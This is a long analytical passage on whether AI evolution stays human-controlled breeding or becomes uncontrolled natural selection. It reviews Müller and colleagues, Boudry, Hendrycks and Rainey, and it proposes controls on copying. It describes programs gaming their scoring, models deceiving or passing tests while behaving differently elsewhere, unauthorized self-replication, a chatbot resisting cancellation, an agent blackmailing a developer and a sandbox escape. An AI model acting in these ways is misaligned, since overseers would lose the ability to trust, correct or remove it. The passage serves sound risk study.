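The researchers in these projects no longer write every test, but they write the procedure that produces the tests, and they can end the run. This is still breeding, because they set the selection criteria indirectly. It would become more like the ecosystem scenario if nobody checked what the later tests measured, since agents and tests could then drift together towards something no one wanted.

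### Thousands of breeders

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, train it further or merge it with another. Müller and colleagues argue that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying is easy and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of people, without a central programme. He adds that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

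Different preferences do prevent convergence on traits that only some users want. They don't prevent it on a trait that helps a model spread among all of them. Suppose programmers, translators and lonely people choose models for quite different reasons, but all of them copy a certain variant 5% more often because its description exaggerates its abilities. If the variant starts at 1% of the models in each group, it will reach half in

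*t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds

of copying. Dogs have converged in this way too. Their breeds differ enormously in size and shape, but most are tame, because nearly every owner wanted a tame dog. With AI, the question is whether any harmful trait is an advantage with every kind of user.

Boudry's answer also covers only who chooses, not who can stop the copying. He and Friederich set a stricter standard in their paper. They wrote that AI stays domesticated only if decisions to copy some systems and discard others follow "some overarching principles of planning". The thousands of hobbyists who copy openly available models have no common plan, so by that standard the population of these models is already only partly domesticated, even though a person makes each copy.

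### Holding attention and serving attackers

A developer may select for obedience but lose influence once the model is in use. Müller and colleagues point out that platforms may then favour systems that keep people engaged, while attackers favour systems that are good at attacking. This later selection could bring back "selfish" traits that the developer had removed.

Boudry agrees that this could do harm but denies that it is blind evolution. He notes that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that the harm came from their pursuit of profit. He also thinks that calling the product selfish explains nothing. In his view, it is simpler to say that people like fluffy dogs than that poodles' genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy. But Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more THC, its main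 intoxicating ingredient.

Whether selection for attention is deliberate depends on what the company knows. Suppose it tests two versions of a companion chatbot that are equally helpful, but one pleads with users who try to cancel. More users of that version stay, so the company keeps it and builds the next version from it. If the company looked only at how many users stayed, it selected for pleading without intending to. The trait spread because it made the chatbot harder to get rid of, which is how a trait for self-preservation would spread in nature. Even Boudry and Friederich accept that thinking in terms of selfish replicators is useful when people copy things without much reflection, and they give addictions and songs that stick in the mind as examples.

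Pleading is still easier to deal with than a wild animal's instinct to survive, because the company can read the conversations, find the cause and remove it if it wants to.

Attackers usually know what they want. A criminal who keeps altering a model and retains the versions that get past spam filters is breeding it by any definition, and the disagreement about such cases is mostly about words. The disagreement becomes substantive if the criminal wants the model to copy itself without authorization, because a breeder who succeeds in producing that ability gives up control of reproduction. Boudry himself thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose.

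### Breeders who get something else

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best. He used unconscious selection as a step towards explaining natural selection. Unconscious selection is common in software too, even among people who write precise criteria.

Adaptive Software's *The artificial life lesson* gives two examples from GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. GenProg produced one program that deleted the file its output was compared with, after which every program received a perfect score. When researchers limited processor use to stop runaway calculations, GenProg produced a program that slept forever and so used no processor time. In both cases people controlled the copying and wrote the scoring rules, but they did not choose what evolved.

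A subtler version of the same problem arises in training language models. People who judge a model's answers can only reward what they believe to be true, so they may teach it to tell them what they already think. This is still a breeder scenario under Müller and colleagues' definition. The GenProg researchers could correct their mistake because the result was obviously useless and they could run the search again. When a model gives answers that its judges like, they may not notice the mistake, and they may not be able to repeat the training.

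### Does competition amount to natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, rejects the distinction. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions, even where AI systems do not copy themselves. He also claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and armed forces could make such selection the dominant influence on AI.

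Hendrycks concedes that people make the decisions but thinks that competition determines many of them in advance. Suppose ten companies all want three more months to test their models, but customers go to whichever releases first. All ten will release early. If people breed AI to be more competitive, Hendrycks sees no point in calling it anything other than natural selection, and he concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Some philosophers of biology would accept his terminology. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is just one type of natural selection.

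Hendrycks cites changes in AI since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep-learning systems replaced such programs because they performed better, although nobody fully understands how they work. Language models then developed abilities their makers had not predicted.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions, which breeding also meets, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Dogs, for example, evolved under the same conditions and became friendlier.

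They also deny that competition has to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to lower its standards. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, an essay based on the paper, extends the argument to rival states, since a government may want a deadly weapon but not one that might turn on it.

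These examples show that competition can reward safety under the right conditions. A plane crash is public, kills paying customers and has a cause that investigators can usually find. A loss of control over an AI system might be rare, slow to appear and mostly harmful to people who never bought it, which would give buyers less reason to pay for safety. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque, but they maintain that neither difference creates a pressure towards selfishness.

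Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly, as any behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. An AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. So is one that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument. It is almost certain that successful AI will often be selfish by this definition, but that doesn't show that it will resist being switched off. In the shift to deep learning, developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. This supports Hendrycks's view that competition limits their choices, but it isn't evidence that competition favours systems that act against their makers.

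### Breeding for intelligence

A breeder who sets the criteria and controls the copying might still lose control by choosing the wrong trait. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers could safely breed animals for more milk or a calmer temperament because these traits don't help an animal escape. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. A figure from the paper, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, shows that control over animals stays constant as the chosen trait increases, while control over AI may weaken as benchmark scores rise.

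In the centre's announcement, Müller and colleagues accept that thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, but they expect selection for intelligence to have the opposite effect on AI. Developers can, however, select for more than one trait. Whether they can make AI more capable without making it less controllable depends on how closely the two traits are linked, and a standard equation from animal breeding shows how. Measure both traits on scales where their heritable variation equals 1, let *r* be the correlation between them, and let *a* and *b* be the strength of selection for capability and for controllability. In each generation,

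- capability changes by *a* + *rb*;
- controllability changes by *ra* + *b*.

If developers select only for capability (*b* = 0), controllability changes by *ra*, so it falls whenever the correlation is negative. To hold it steady they need *b* = −*ra*, which reduces the gain in capability to *a*(1 − *r*²). With *a* = 1:

| Correlation *r* | Change in controllability if developers ignore it | Gain in capability if they hold controllability steady |
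|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.91 |
| −0.8 | −0.80 | 0.36 |

Keeping control reduces progress by a tenth or less if the negative link is weak, but by more than half if it is strong, in which case competitors who ignore controllability will advance almost three times as fast. The equation assumes small, random variation, so it only illustrates the trade-off. Nobody has measured *r* for AI systems. Müller and colleagues assert in their reply to Boudry that usefulness trades off against controllability, but they don't estimate how strongly.

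Boudry's evidence that the link is weak comes from chess. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This refutes the idea that every increase in cognitive ability brings a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry and Friederich describe such a program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and note that it does not understand what it is or how people trained it. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. Chess therefore provides little evidence about the kind of ability that worries Müller and colleagues.

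AI may also have an advantage over domesticated animals because it has no wild ancestors. Domestication never fully removed the instincts that animals inherited from theirs, so dogs still sometimes bite, and cattle struggle when people slaughter them. But AI does learn from text by people who have such instincts, and Boudry attributes threatening or deceptive output mainly to imitation of that text.

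### Judging by behaviour

Müller and colleagues also argue that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge systems by their behavior because they can't understand the systems' inner workings. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.9997<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). At a million uses a day, that would mean 300 dangerous failures daily. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million tests without a dangerous failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use.

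In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that judging AI by its behaviour carries some risk but considers it normal. For thousands of years, breeders chose dogs by how they looked and behaved, without knowing anything about genetics. Boudry and Friederich had already written that opaque AI would return engineering to this stage.

The history of breeding is less reassuring than this suggests. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders often ended up with poisonous plants when a dormant gene became active again. *'Teleonomes in Tatters'*, a study of dogs with extreme features, describes how breeding for very flat faces has left some dogs unable to breathe, sleep or exercise properly. Breeders completely controlled these dogs' reproduction and still damaged functions they weren't selecting for. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, and growers can stop planting the variety.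 That works only if someone notices the fault before the variety is everywhere, and if the variety can be withdrawn.

Testing also changes which faults remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants have a harmful tendency, and tests reveal it in 90 of them. If developers discard those 90, the harmful share falls from 10% to about 1.1% (10 of 910). But the same tests cannot detect the remaining ten, and if these reproduce as well as the rest, repeating the tests will never remove them. Boudry points to rising scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working. This is some evidence, but if developers use the same tests to choose their models, the scores will make the models seem better behaved than they are elsewhere.

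Boudry and Friederich object that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolves. This holds for deliberate deception, but selection can also produce systems that behave differently during tests without having any goals to hide, as happened with Z80 programs.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that selfishness could build up by Darwinian evolution only if each generation became slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and reacting. Nobody has shown this happening in AI, and developers do retrain models that misbehave. The objection is strong, but it weakens when variants multiply too fast for people to examine every generation closely.

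### Evidence that would decide

Rana and Singh warn that the breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to regulate without measurable thresholds. Most of Boudry's disagreements with Müller and colleagues are also about quantities that nobody has measured.

Records of which model variants descend from which would show what is being selected. Researchers could compare the variants that leave the most descendants with the ones that best do what their users say they want. If the two groups largely overlap, Boudry's picture of many breeders is accurate. If traits that nobody asked for, especially ones that make a system hard to remove, predict the number of descendants just as well, the population is closer to an ecosystem. A developer could test control over copying directly with a trial recall, withdrawing a variant and counting how many copies are still running a month later.

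Hendrycks's argument implies that companies that delay a release to make it safer will lose customers to those that don't, while the aviation example suggests that customers will leave a company after a serious failure. Sales figures from before and after such delays and failures could show which effect is larger.

Researchers could also test the link between capability and controllability by breeding many variants from one model. They would measure how capable each variant is and how reliably it accepts correction or shutdown, using tests that play no part in choosing the variants. A negative correlation that grew stronger as capability rose would support Müller and colleagues. To find out how much breeders miss when they judge variants by behaviour, one team could plant a rare fault in some variants without telling the breeding team, then count how many of those variants' descendants still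 carry it.

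## The argument that uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous

If people lost control over which AI systems reproduce, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the consequences could be catastrophic. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. AI systems will come to copy themselves, with inherited differences, outside human control.
2. Selection among these systems will favour cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation.
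3. The resulting lineages will compete with people for energy, computing power and data.
4. They will adapt faster than people can respond.

If all four hold, people could lose resources they need to survive and be unable to get them back. In the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans".

Doubts about the four premises compound. If the first has a 70% probability, and each later one has a 70% probability if those before it are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%. That would still be alarming for a danger of this size.

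Boudry answered the April paper in May, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and then in a letter to PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied to the letter in July. The two sides agree on much. Boudry and Friederich had already accepted that superintelligent AI could gravely endanger human societies if it reproduced without supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. They and Müller's group disagree about how near this is and how bad it would be.

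### Why the argument needs no human-level intelligence

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume a very intelligent system. One of them, instrumental convergence, holds that such a system would protect itself and seek power because both help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums this up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In Quillette, Boudry objects that the argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. He finds it strange that people neglect natural selection, which has certainly produced selfish and aggressive creatures and also works in software.

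Selection can also produce manipulators that have no intelligence, and Müller and colleagues give the rabies virus as an example. According to Inside Science, infected dogs and wolves attack animals they would normally flee. They also lose the ability to swallow, so infectious saliva fills their mouths. Both changes help the virus spread through bites. A team led by the veterinary researcher Karsten Hueffer found that a very small piece of the virus was enough to change an animal's behaviour. The host's far greater intelligence doesn't protect it, because the virus acts directly on its body.

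The Brighter Side of News reports that the human weak points Müller and colleagues list include the appetite for sugar and the desire for affection and attention, which language models can already exploit. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 discussion of machines that evolve physically, argues that robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, and that large numbers of them might cooperate as ants do.

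The rabies example shows that a system can manipulate a more intelligent one. It is weaker evidence that such a system could dominate, since rabies has killed many mammals without displacing them. The virus also took a long time to evolve to fit its hosts, whereas a language model would need less because it has already learned a great deal about people from their writing.

For these reasons, Müller and colleagues regard human-level intelligence as an arbitrary milestone. In a passage Boudry quotes, they suggest that the point at which evolvable AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity may be more critical.

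### How near is uncontrolled copying?

Boudry's letter called Müller and colleagues' assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". They responded by citing Palisade Research's study of self-copying agents and an experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. The April paper had been more guarded, acknowledging that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News.

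These experiments support part of the first premise. For evolution to be uncontrolled, copies would also have to escape the laboratory, differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and multiply faster than people delete them. Inherited differences might not arise, because copies of a model's weights are identical and some of Hintze's replicators evolved to stop mutating.

It is possible to estimate how fast people would have to delete them. Suppose the copies would double every five days if nobody removed any. Their growth rate is then

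ln 2 / 5 ≈ 0.139 per day

and the population shrinks if people remove more than about 14% of the copies each day. In other words, the average copy has to survive for at least a week. An alert company might clean its machines faster than that, but a household with an old television box might never notice. Zhou and Freeman's replicator would take days to double, so at that speed its survival would depend largely on neglected devices.

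Boudry expects an escape eventually, and biology offers many precedents. *Getting Back to Nature*, a 2019 review, explains that many domesticated animals and plants have established themselves in the wild, even though domestication can leave them poorly suited to it. The animals do not immediately become wild again. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped model would likewise start with the behaviour its developers trained into it. That would give people some time before selection changed it much, unless someone had trained it to attack.

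The two sides also disputed a comparison with COVID-19. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues said he had misread their point, which was that scientists knew before the pandemic the routes by which new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew every route, since many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source of a pandemic.

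Boudry is right that the difference in history matters. The ancestors of the coronavirus had already spread, while no AI lineage has done so outside a test. But regulation can be useful without anticipating every route to harm. Boudry himself says that a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have lowered the risk.

Neither side can tell when the danger would arise. Müller and colleagues say that AI development is opaque and may accelerate itself, so no one should be very confident about timing. This caution applies both to their own warning that evolvable AI may emerge soon and to Boudry's doubts.

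### Is it deception if nothing depends on it?

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from digital worlds such as Tierra, where parasites and cheats evolved without anyone designing them. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour is the default wherever replicators vary and compete in an ecosystem.

Cooperation can evolve under the same conditions, as it did for a time in Tierra. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes a world that starts with random programs, which must divide limited energy between computing, interacting and copying themselves. Both cooperation and defection can emerge there. Selection therefore favours whatever spreads, whether by cheating or by cooperating, but programs that cooperate with one another may not cooperate with people.

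The July exchange was about whether today's language models already deceive. Boudry explains that deception in biology means sending false information that benefits the sender's own survival or reproduction. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't understand the deception, but the genes for the markings become more common if it works. He argues that a deployed language model doesn't benefit in this way, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, a model that produces a lie is only continuing a text in which a lie fits, just as it will write a declaration of undying love when continuing a romance.

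Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gives a reason for this difference in his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. Animals that fail to stay alive leave no further descendants, so all their abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. AI training instead selects parameters and procedures for how well they perform tasks.

bturtel, in *Darwin’s LLMs*, objects that the replicator need not be the whole model. It can be any pattern of weights that makes people more likely to copy the model containing it. A tendency to tell users what they want to hear would then benefit from its own effect if people preferred models that had it.

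Boudry's own account in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* contains a similar feedback. Boudry writes that deception seems to lower a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that deceive. If that is true, a model's future does depend on its deception, and models that deceive unnoticed have an advantage over those that get caught. This selection may be weak, since developers change many other things between versions.

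Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception came from evolution or from training, and they cite an *IEEE Spectrum* article about an AI agent that blackmailed a developer. A system could use such leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Deception would then help to cause uncontrolled evolution instead of resulting from it.

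The argument does not depend on whether a false message counts as deception, because an agent that obtains a password by sending one has the password either way. But getting from one password to a self-replicating lineage takes many steps, and there is no particular reason to expect a system that only imitates human text to keep taking them.

Boudry therefore distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive, from the narrow targets of AI systems, which depend on the situation. He quotes the AI researcher Jerry Kaplan's view that even a superintelligent system would wait for input. In reply, readers commenting on the essay described an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If their description is accurate, an agent with a long task doesn't simply wait,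 and it can do harm without wanting to survive. The incident isn't evidence of selection, though, because nothing suggests that agents with this tendency left more copies.

Boudry also says that to be persuaded, he would need to see deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness that is heritable and gives an advantage in the environment where selection takes place. Neither side cites such a result for language models.

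### Parasites, squirrels and shared resources

Müller and colleagues argue that AI and humanity use the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will eventually divert some that people need to live. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists these resources as energy, computing power and data. Of the three, only energy and computing power can run out through use, because a program that copies a file leaves the original data in place.

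"Sooner or later" could also mean a long time. A million household devices drawing 10 watts each would use 10 megawatts, or about 0.0003% of the world's electricity. To use 1%, a lineage would need about 3.5 billion devices. Long before that, it could do serious harm by taking over a few important computers, such as those of a hospital or a power company.

Boudry draws comfort from ecology, where parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely eat all their prey. A simple model shows why a parasite might evolve restraint. Suppose one program uses a computer heavily and spreads quickly, but its owner soon notices and removes it. Another spreads more slowly and stays hidden for longer:

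| | Greedy program | Restrained program |
|---|---|---|
| New machines infected per day if all are vulnerable | 2 | 1 |
| Average days before removal | 2 | 10 |
| New copies left by each copy | 4 | 10 |
| Growth rate per day while vulnerable machines are plentiful | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of machines that must be vulnerable for it to persist | 25% | 10% |

The growth rate is the number of new infections per day minus the daily removal rate. The greedy program spreads faster at first but dies out once fewer than a quarter of the machines are vulnerable, while the restrained one continues. The model supports Boudry's point about the long run, but the greedy program could still do great damage early on.

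Selection also favors restraint only when harm reduces the parasite's own spread. The restrained program could still steal every password on a computer if nobody noticed. Similarly, Inside Science notes that people usually die of rabies without infecting anyone else, so a milder course in people would barely affect the virus's spread. People who depend on infected computers would be in much the same position, because the program's host is the computer, not the person.

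The comparison with parasites also fits the third premise poorly, because that premise is about competition, and a competitor does not need its rival the way a parasite needs its host. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels in much of Britain without depending on them. Boudry acknowledges one large exception to his rule: humans drove several species of large animals extinct in the late Pleistocene. He replies that those animals were unintelligent, whereas feral AI would face well-behaved AI on the human side. That may be so, but the reassurance then depends on the strength of people's allies rather than on ecology.

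For now, AI systems need people to supply their electricity and repair their hardware, a dependence that Müller and colleagues recognize, according to The Brighter Side of News. A lineage that ruined industrial society would therefore ruin itself, but natural selection has no foresight and would not prevent this. Müller and colleagues cite cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier life. The microbes caused this change by thriving, without any hostility to other organisms.

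### Could defenders keep up?

The fourth premise combines two speeds, that of spreading and that of adapting. If a population doubles every *T* days and people take *D* days to respond, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2<sup>*D*/*T*</sup>

If people take 30 days to respond, a replicator that doubles every five days will have grown 64-fold by then. One that doubles daily will have grown about a billion-fold, unless it runs out of machines first. A fivefold increase in speed can therefore turn a manageable outbreak into a worldwide one.

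Adaptation by blind selection is usually slow. If each round of copying took five days, a variant with a 10% advantage would take eight months to grow from 1% of a population to half, and defenders often update their software sooner than that. Müller and colleagues expect AI to adapt much faster because it could pass on what it learns and redesign itself. Defensive measures would also favour any variants that could evade them, giving those variants an advantage far larger than 10%.

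Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always updated their protection long before a virus reached every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe.

Security companies already look for unfamiliar malware, share what they find and distribute fixes, and they could do the same against AI replicators. But AI replicators could be harder to contain if they can find new methods of attack themselves. A virus that alters its own code typically changes its appearance but keeps its method of attack, so a person has to write a better one. An AI agent capable of finding new methods would not have to wait for a person to do this. Malware has also been expensive, and after decades societies have learned to live with it but have not eliminated it.

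Boudry's other answer is that docile AI could hunt feral AI. Defenders could run the best models in large data centres, while a hidden replicator might be limited to a small model on stolen hardware. But unlike a replicator, defenders would need permission to enter other people's computers. They would also have to trust the hunters with wide access to those computers, so the plan works only if people have kept control of their most capable systems.

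Governments have begun to consider what they would do if ordinary defences failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines specialized AI tools and two more drastic measures, shutting down the global internet and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics. Both measures would disable systems that people depend on.

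People might also lose time working out what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the exercise, identifying who or what was behind the attack proved key to shaping the international response.

Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only if it improved itself so quickly that it won before anyone responded, which he considers very implausible. He is probably right that sudden extinction would require something like that, but societies could also slowly lose ground to an AI population they never managed to eradicate. Quillette notes that centuries of effort have eliminated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

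### Would it be a major transition in evolution?

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a major evolutionary transition. John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry introduced this idea in 1995 for the rare events that reorganized life at a new level. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives their two main criteria:

- the way life stores and transmits information changes;
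- units that could once replicate independently can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger whole.

The origin of complex cells meets the second criterion. A bacterium came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon, and the bacterium's descendants, the mitochondria, can no longer reproduce outside the cell. Critics noticed that some events on the original list of eight met only the first criterion. Human language, for example, changed how information passes between generations, but people can still have children outside any particular society.

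The abstract of *Evolvable AI* in The Living Library describes a possible shift in the units and substrates of evolution, or "Life 2.0". Müller and colleagues see early signs of this shift in growing complexity, new forms of inheritance such as merged models, and teams of agents that work as a single unit. They also name two thresholds that AI has not yet crossed, self-maintenance and open-ended evolution.

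Brooks, in Open Forum, replies that trends like these also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition. As an example of a real transition, he gives the change from RNA to DNA, which made genetic information more stable and separated it from the proteins that carry out most of a cell's functions. A wholly new realm of intelligent life would also qualify.

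AI comes closer to meeting the 1995 criteria for information than those for individuality. Merging models is a new way of passing on what a system has learned. But anyone can copy a single agent out of a team and run it alone, so the team has not become an individual in the way a cell has.

Even a genuine major transition would not imply that AI replaces people. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* emphasizes that simpler and more complex forms of life coexist after a transition, as the continued abundance of bacteria shows. This does not guarantee the survival of any particular species, but it means that Szathmáry's warning about replacement has to rest on the four premises. The idea of a major transition suggests how large the change could be, but it is not further evidence of danger.

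### People and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed a different transition, in which people and AI become parts of the same individual. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the opening of their PNAS article. Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system spread through the world's institutions that advises people, learns from them and changes them in turn, but would not need to reproduce. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists early signs they see, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

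For selection to act on people and AI together, the combination would have to leave offspring that resemble it. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) uses a laboratory experiment to show how outside circumstances can impose this. The experimenters used two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed green and the other red, so an equal mixture looked yellow. They put mixtures into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones.

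When the experimenters chose communities at random, the green strain had taken over every one after 35 rounds because it grew faster. When they chose the yellowest communities, the mixture survived. The bacteria could not reproduce as a pair on their own, but the wells and the sampling made this possible, so selection between communities overcame selection between cells.

Rainey thinks a simple rule could do the same for people and AI. If every child received a device containing a copy of what the parents' devices had learned, families would pass on genes and software together. Combinations that led to more children would become more common. He worries that a state or religious group could use such a rule to steer people's behaviour.

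Human generations are long, however. At 25 years each, a combination with a 10% advantage would take about 1,200 years to spread from 1% of families to half, and AI systems would have changed radically many times by then.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, mentions a faster possibility involving companies. Companies compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If an AI system contained a company's routines and knowledge, someone could copy the system elsewhere and recruit new staff to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the combinations of AI and staff that spread best. Companies might then select and train people according to how well they followed the system's routines.

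The danger in this kind of future would be that people become subordinate to AI. AI would gain little from destroying them, because the two would reproduce together. Rainey observes that parts of a larger individual lose much of their autonomy, and that the party that started the merger need not end up in charge. Mitochondria, for example, lost most of their genes and now mainly supply energy. People could become similarly essential and subordinate, even though they created AI. Hochberg is less worried, calling such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and produced more stable forms of organization.

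A more stable whole isn't necessarily good for its parts, though, and people, unlike mitochondria, care about their freedom. Evolutionary theory also leaves open what it would be like to belong to such a whole. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organization a human–AI combination would need to count as a single mind.

The process Rainey and Hochberg propose is speculative, but it could begin with people willingly using systems that work well, and it doesn't depend on AI escaping control. Rainey and Hochberg also warn, as Müller and colleagues do, that AI evolving under its own Darwinian principles could become uncontrollable.

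### The appeal to precaution

Because nobody can settle these questions yet, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues go further and say the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

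The two rules differ in an important way. The Rio principle requires measures to be cost-effective, which allows people to weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars, roughly a year of the world's output, and a measure would reduce its probability by one in 10,000. The measure is then worth up to

10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup>

dollars, or 10 billion. A rule that looks only at the worst outcome provides no such limit, and would justify almost any expense to prevent an extremely unlikely disaster.

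Boudry criticizes precaution because its advocates count the risks of a new technology but tend to overlook the harm of doing without it. He blames it for the opposition to nuclear power that kept coal and other fossil fuels in use, leading to deaths from air pollution. He also cites Denmark and the UK, which restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused more clots than the vaccine did.

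In those cases people could compare the harms, at least afterwards. The harm from AI might be irreversible, and nobody can yet measure its probability. Boudry recognizes this difference and notes that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for severe and irreversible risks.

The disagreement matters little for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry also supports, because few people would lose anything. It matters more for the demand, in the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that central human control over the reproduction of AI be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would restrict models that anyone can download, which benefit many people. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how likely the four premises are, which precaution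 alone can't determine.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to expertise, saying that their intuition and Hendrycks's both support immediate regulation. But their April paper drew on Hendrycks's work, so the two judgements are not independent. Boudry replies that the debate needs people who understand what it means for a creature to have goals or interests, such as psychologists and biologists. This is a fair criticism of AI forecasting in general but a weak one of this paper, since Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists.

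A better reason to act early is that a growing population of replicators is easiest to remove while it is small.

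## Controls on copying, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection stops if copying stops, if copies no longer inherit differences, or if no variant does better than another. The main proposals for controlling evolvable AI each target one of these conditions. Müller and colleagues made theirs in the April 2026 paper, and Rana and Singh answered in July with more specific requirements:

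| What the control targets | Müller and colleagues | Rana and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself; licensing; staged releases | No unsupervised self-deployment; no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing; sandboxes; shutdown tests |
| Inheritance | Review of adapters and merges, with records of their origin | Lineage records; signed variants that developers can revoke |
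| Selection | Routine tests that make deception costly | An assessment of which traits rewards, markets and evasion favour |

### Permission to copy

Under a permission rule, the software that starts new instances would wait for a person's approval. This is practical for a system that rarely needs a copy, but a coding agent might start hundreds of helpers a day, and people asked to approve each one will soon stop reading the requests. A person could instead approve a task along with a maximum number of instances.

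That maximum has to cover the whole family, not each agent separately. Suppose every agent may start three helpers. If the helpers can't start their own, there are never more than four agents. If they can, ten generations of helpers bring the total to

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3<sup>10</sup> = 88,573

although no agent has broken its limit.

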